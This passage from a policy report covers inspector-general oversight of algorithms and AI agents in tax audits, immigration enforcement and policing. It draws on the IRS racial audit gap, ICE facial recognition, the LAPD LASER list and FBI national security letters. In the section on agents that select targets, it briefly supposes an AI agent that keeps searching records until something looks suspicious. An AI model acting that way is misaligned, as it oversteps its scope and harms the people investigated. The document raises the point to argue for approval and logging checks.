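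Organized fraud needs different treatment. GAO estimated that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion from US unemployment programs during the pandemic, and much of that money will never be recovered. As with suspicious tax refunds, the agent should be able to hold the first payment of a new claim that shows strong signs of a stolen identity, as long as a person reviews the hold within about three working days. If nobody reviews it in time, the agency should make the payment unless it can show specific evidence of fraud in that case. Agencies will dislike this rule during a surge of claims, but without it a temporary hold can become a refusal without anyone having decided to refuse the claim.

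## Oversight of AI in tax, immigration and police enforcement

People notice when their benefit payments stop, but they may never learn that an AI agent put them on a list for a tax audit, an immigration raid or police surveillance. Enforcement produces fewer complaints and appeals than benefits do, so an inspector general has to find errors without much help from the people they affect.

### Why enforcement is harder to oversee

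A taxpayer who gets an audit letter doesn't see the score that led to it, and someone whose phone records the FBI has obtained usually isn't notified. Even people who suspect a mistake can rarely prove it, because the agencies keep their selection methods secret.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Tax cheats would adjust their returns if the IRS published what triggers an audit, and a smuggler who learned of an investigation could destroy the evidence. An agency also shouldn't name people it suspected and then cleared. These reasons justify withholding particular details, but not hiding how often a system picks the wrong people or whether it picks one group more than another.

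Errors of omission are even harder to find, because nobody complains about not being investigated. TIGTA, the Treasury's IG for tax administration, found a large one in the IRS's audits of partnerships with at least $10 million in assets. The number of these partnerships filing returns rose from about 140,500 in 2011 to nearly 335,000 in 2023, while the share the IRS audited fell from 2.7% to below 0.1%. In October 2023 the IRS wrote to 483 partnerships about discrepancies in their balance sheets. It got no reply from 163 and rejected the evidence from another 182. It opened no audits based on these results, because it lacked staff and the legal deadline was approaching.

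An agency's own data can also hide the cases its model misses. The agency learns the truth only about people it investigates, so if its model never flags a certain kind of fraud, its records will contain few examples of that fraud. A new model trained on those records will probably miss it too.

### How the IRS chooses whom to audit

The IRS avoids this problem by auditing some returns at random, about 14,000 or 15,000 a year in the early 2010s. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, which shows what kinds of error occur across all returns. The IRS chooses returns for its ordinary audits using a mix of simple rules, risk scores and human judgment.

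Many of those audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and moderate incomes. About 19% of taxpayers claimed it in 2014, but returns claiming it have accounted for 40% or more of individual audits in recent years. The IRS picked about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns for 2014 with a program called the Dependent Database, which applies rules and risk scores to tax returns, birth records and custody records, largely to find people who wrongly claim a child. It selects returns without a human reviewing them.

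Most of these audits happen by mail, and about two-thirds begin before the IRS has paid the refund. The IRS holds the money and asks for proof, such as school records showing where the child lives. A taxpayer who doesn't reply usually loses the credit.

IRS audits put a lot of pressure on low-income taxpayers. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn et al., 2022) found that the IRS had recently audited the lowest earners at the same rate as the highest, although misreporting becomes more common as income rises.

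### How researchers measured a racial gap

The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers their race, so it couldn't look up whether it audited one racial group more than another. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues estimated the difference in audit rates in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), using about 148 million returns for 2014, 780,000 ordinary audits and nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

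They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighborhood. Suppose 12% of all taxpayers are Black, which makes the starting odds 12 to 88. If a taxpayer's full name is three times as common among Black people as among others, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in that neighborhood, the odds become:

(12 ÷ 88) × 3 × 4 ≈ 1.64

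Odds of 1.64 to 1 are a probability of about 62%. The calculation assumes that names and neighborhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which isn't quite true.

The researchers therefore estimated the gap in two ways. One method counted this taxpayer as 62% Black and 38% non-Black when averaging audit rates, which tends to understate the gap. The other measured how steeply audit rates rose with the probability of being Black, which tends to overstate it. To check that the true figure lay between the two, they matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that include race.

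The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The difference was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, which is large compared with the overall audit rate of 0.54%. Black taxpayers claim the Earned Income Tax Credit more often, but that explains only part of the gap. Among people who claimed the credit, the IRS still audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others.

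### What caused the gap

The researchers used the random audits to test other ways of choosing EITC returns. They kept the total number of audits the same and changed only what they were selecting for. The figures below come from the more conservative of their two methods.

| What the selection looks for | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
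| Predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted unpaid tax from any cause | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual unpaid tax from any cause | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Selecting audits by overclaimed credits reproduces most of the racial gap in audit rates, while selecting them by total unpaid tax reverses it. Suppose one taxpayer wrongly claims a nephew and gets $3,000 too much in credits. Another hides enough business income to appear eligible for the EITC and underpays by $20,000, of which $2,000 is credits. A system based only on credits picks the first taxpayer. Black claimants were more likely to make errors about children, partly because the rules fit some families badly, while the people hiding the most business income were disproportionately non-Black.

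Prediction errors also seem to have contributed. Actual overclaims would produce a gap of about 1.1 percentage points, but the observed gap was almost two. The birth records the IRS used were more likely to lack the father's details when the taxpayer was Black, which may have made some valid claims look suspicious.

There is a practical argument for the IRS's choice. Auditing an EITC return without much business income cost about $23, compared with $370 for one with substantial business income. Looking for all unpaid tax would raise costs nearly tenfold, while the average error found would rise by only about 70%. The extra revenue would still far exceed the extra cost, but an agency with a fixed staff would have to do fewer audits. Although the choice belongs to the IRS, an IG can make sure that somebody has made it openly, because a decision about which errors matter most is easy to miss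 inside a scoring program.

Outside researchers could not have done any of this work alone. Two of the eight authors worked for the IRS and the Treasury, and the IRS told members of the team how it selects returns. Treasury economists handled the steps that needed names and gave the other researchers anonymized results. The published study reports audit rates without revealing how to avoid an audit, so the IRS could have published similar figures itself.

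TIGTA has the same legal access to tax data, and it came close to the finding in 2021, when it reported that the IRS was auditing a disproportionate number of EITC claimants in five southern states. But it didn't estimate claimants' race, so it didn't identify the racial gap that outside researchers later found.

### What the IRS changed

IRS Commissioner Danny Werfel acknowledged the disparity in May 2023. In *Prepared Remarks* that September, Werfel (2023) promised fewer mail audits of tax credits, a revised risk score, two pilots of other selection methods and public reports on the results. He also said the IRS would never use estimates of race to choose whom to audit.

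TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) reports that the IRS's main division for individual taxpayers opened 86,521 EITC audits in fiscal year 2024, 53% fewer than the year before. Halving the audits spared many people but doesn't by itself change who gets audited. If the IRS had halved the audit rates for both Black and other claimants in 2014, it would still have audited Black claimants almost three times as often. TIGTA also found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity, and the IRS agreed to define one.

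GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) found a flaw in how the IRS judged its audit selection program. The main measure was the share of audits that led to no change in the tax owed, and the IRS counted an unanswered letter as a change. Suppose 100 people get letters, 50 never reply, 30 reply and owe more, and 20 reply and owe the same. The IRS would report a no-change rate of 20%, although the rate among those who replied was 40%. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply, so a program that learned from these results could keep choosing people who don't reply. Some of the program's risk scores also varied by sex and dated from 2001.

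GAO made 16 recommendations in three reports that covered these and other IRS systems, and the IRS had carried out only two by December 2025. In June 2025, the IRS had 43 AI uses for tax compliance and fraud, 18 of them operating. In most cases the AI suggests whom to investigate and an employee decides. But the IRS has lost nearly a third of its audit staff, according to Money (2026), and one official told GAO that the agency might not deploy a model for prioritizing audits because it might have nobody to do them. In May 2025, TIGTA recommended that the IRS use audit results to help monitor and refine these models, which will be harder if fewer audits produce fewer results. Staff cuts could also push the IRS back toward the $23 audits.

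### What immigration enforcement uses

ICE uses software at several stages between finding a person and deporting them. Its Investigative Case Management system, built by Palantir, lets investigators search information from across the federal government. In 2025 ICE paid Palantir to add ImmigrationOS, which is meant to help the agency decide whom to arrest first and to track who has left the country.

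ICE also uses a "Hurricane Score" to estimate how likely people awaiting a decision outside detention are to abscond, and officers can use it when deciding how closely to monitor them. An older tool recommended whether to detain people. In 2015 the Homeland Security IG found it slow and ineffective at identifying whom to release. Reuters later reported that ICE had changed the tool in 2017 so that it could no longer recommend release. An auditor who tested only how well the tool predicted risk would have missed this, because ICE had changed how it used the prediction.

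Immigration officers can now use a facial recognition app called Mobile Fortify to photograph a person on the street and search government databases for a match. ICE also has a contract with Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. Even a small error rate can produce several false matches when the database is large. If a system has a one-in-ten-million chance of confusing any two strangers, a search of 100 million faces will produce about ten false matches on average, and the officer may see only the closest one.

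In January 2026 Senators Mark Warner and Tim Kaine asked the Homeland Security IG to investigate these purchases. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026), they asked whether the department records false matches in the field and whether officers have detained US citizens after using biometric data. Cuffari (2026) replied that his office had just announced an audit of how the department collects, shares and secures biometric and personal data for immigration enforcement, and that it would address a number of their questions. But the audit's stated objective is to check whether the department handles the data according to law and policy, so it could end without measuring how often the matches are wrong. The audit was still under way that spring, according to FedScoop, while the department was restricting his office's access to several databases.

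### Two other checks that weakened

The department's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties could investigate complaints and advise on new policies before they took effect. In March 2025 the department moved to eliminate it, along with two immigration ombudsman offices. A spokesperson said the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement. After advocacy groups sued, the department said it would continue the work the law requires, but it had already removed most of the staff who did it. Cuffari's office can also take complaints, but it has less capacity to handle individual cases, and it usually reviews a policy after it has begun.

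In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, leaving it with too few members to act as a board. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* reports that the board had been reviewing the use of facial recognition at airports. In May 2025 a judge ordered the reinstatement of two dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, both technology experts. An appeals court soon put the order on hold, and *Slaughter* has since weakened the judge's reasoning.

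### How a police list fell apart

The inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Department works for a civilian board, not for the police chief. In 2018, after protests by local activists, the board asked for a review of the department's data-driven policing. One program, LASER, ranked "chronic offenders" by points. A person got five points for each of several facts, such as gang membership or a past arrest with a handgun, and one point for each recent encounter with the police.

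Under that last rule, an officer who stopped a man because he was on the list could add a point, even if the man had done nothing wrong. The point moved him up the list and made another stop, and another point, more likely.

The inspector general's report, published in March 2019, found that 44% of the people on the list had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had never been arrested for a gun crime. Officers had applied the criteria inconsistently, and the records were too poor to show whether the program reduced crime. The department had suspended the list during the review, and it ended the whole program a month after the report. It kept using PredPol, software that predicted where crimes would happen, until April 2020. The chief cited cost as the reason for stopping.

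The report worked partly because the inspector general could read the list itself and a board with authority over the department discussed the findings in public. But the list had existed for years by then, and checking 50 names much earlier would probably have raised the same doubts.

### What the Justice Department's IG found in secret files

A national security letter is a demand from the FBI for customer records from a phone company, bank or credit bureau. No judge approves it, and the company usually can't tell the customer. The FBI made about 8,500 requests in 2000 and about 56,000 in 2004, after Congress loosened the rules in 2001. Very few of the people affected could have complained, because they didn't know about the requests.

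Congress ordered the Justice Department's IG to examine the letters and report publicly, with any secret material in a separate annex. The IG's auditors read 77 case files in four field offices. They found 22 possible violations in 17 of the files, such as the FBI getting records it hadn't asked for, and the FBI had reported none of the 22. The FBI had identified only 26 possible violations nationwide in three years. The auditors also found that the FBI had understated its use of the letters in its reports to Congress.

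The worst discovery was that FBI staff had used at least 739 "exigent letters," rather than national security letters, to ask phone companies for records at once. Many cited emergencies that didn't exist and promised subpoenas that nobody had requested.

The IG published the report in March 2007. The FBI's director accepted responsibility, and the bureau banned exigent letters, created a compliance office and checked a sample of its files nationwide. In 2008 the IG found that the FBI's own reviewers had missed some violations, and it published further reports in 2010 and 2014. These audits are probably the best model for auditing a secret AI agent, because the auditors compared original files with the official count, Congress guaranteed them a public report, and they followed up over several years.

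### When an IG protects rights

Law professor Shirin Sinnar compared several inspector general (IG) investigations of national security programs in *Protecting Rights from Within?* (2013). She found that IGs could be very good at exposing secret practices, identifying rule violations and getting agencies to change their procedures. They were much less successful at helping victims or holding senior officials responsible. They also did little to restrain abuses when the law was unclear or government lawyers had approved the conduct.

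The national security letters fit this pattern. The IG could compare the files with a statute and written guidelines, and the procedures improved. But most people whose records the FBI wrongly obtained never found out, and the IG couldn't settle whether the FBI should have had such broad powers.

A later case shows that finding a rule violation can do little to protect people's privacy. In 2023 the Homeland Security IG reported that ICE and two other parts of the department had bought people's phone location data without completing the required privacy assessments. The finding was useful, but an agency can satisfy it by completing the assessments. The audit didn't settle whether the government should need a warrant to buy a record of someone's movements. ICE said it had stopped using the data by early 2024. The senators' letter two years later lists a new ICE contract with Penlink for tools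 that track mobile devices.

Courts and legislatures should decide what the law means, so an inspector general has good reason to be cautious about interpreting it. But an inspector general can still report the effects of a lawful program. If an AI agent's choices lead officers to detain 40 citizens by mistake, the public should learn that number even if every officer followed the rules.

### Checks for an agent that selects targets

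An agent that reads tips, searches databases, writes case summaries and recommends whom to investigate can do more damage than a risk score because it also chooses which evidence to collect. If told to find grounds for suspicion, it can keep searching until something looks odd. It should therefore need a person's approval before it opens sensitive records such as phone locations, and its action log should include searches that found nothing.

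| Requirement | Past failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| A named official approves in writing what the agent looks for | The IRS's focus on credits, which widened the racial gap |
| The IG reviews some cases that the agent passed over | The partnerships that the IRS didn't audit |
| The IG compares wrongful selections between groups | A disparity that outside researchers had to measure |
| Earlier stops don't count as evidence of guilt | The points system in Los Angeles |
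| Officers record every false match | Unknown error rates for facial recognition |
| The summary includes facts in the person's favor | FBI surveillance applications that left such facts out |

The cases that the agent passed over are the hardest to review. If one in 200 of them involves a serious offense, a random sample of 300 has a 78% chance of including at least one. For taxes, the IG can use the IRS's random audits. The police can't search random homes to see what their software missed, so in policing and immigration the IG should have investigators reread the tips and records the agency already holds. This will miss crimes that left no trace in the files, but it doesn't intrude on anyone new.

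Comparing groups may require estimating people's race. The IG should do this on a separate copy of the data and never give the agency individual estimates, so that they can't influence whom it targets.

A person should also check the original evidence before the agency arrests someone, searches a home or freezes an account. A facial match alone should never be enough. Because this check could slow an urgent case, officers should be able to act at once when someone is in danger, but a supervisor should then review the evidence within a day. The IG should track how often officers use this exception, because the FBI sometimes used exigent letters to get phone records when there was no emergency.

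### Getting secret findings to legislators and courts

Much of what the IG learns about such an agent will have to stay secret, but the IG can publish part of each report and put the rest in a secret annex for the relevant committees in Congress. The public part should give the number of people selected, the error rate, the differences between groups and the agency's response. The annex can explain the agent's instructions and the cases behind the figures. If the agency wants to remove something from the public part, it should have to identify the harm publication would cause. The IG should then tell the committees what it removed.

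Congress should set the deadline for the public version in law, as it did for the national security letters. Otherwise, an agency could delay publication by arguing over each sentence. Some members of Congress may leak secrets or ignore the annex, but it would be worse if only the agency read it.

Courts need the names of the people affected by an AI agent's mistakes. In a criminal case, the Constitution requires prosecutors to give the defense evidence that favors the accused, but they can't disclose an error they don't know about. The inspector general should send prosecutors a list of cases in which the agent made a serious mistake, and prosecutors should have 30 days to tell the judge. Sometimes the judge will decide that the error made no difference. If the details are classified, federal law already lets a judge review them privately and approve a summary for the defense. In 2023 a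 New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a defendant details of the facial recognition search that had helped identify him, so courts can deal with this kind of evidence when they know it exists.

Immigration cases need a stronger rule. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, and many people in their courts have no lawyer. Some people wrongly selected by an AI agent may leave the country before any judge learns of the error. The agency should have to directly notify everyone the AI agent wrongly selected, at their last known address abroad if necessary, and explain how to reopen the case.
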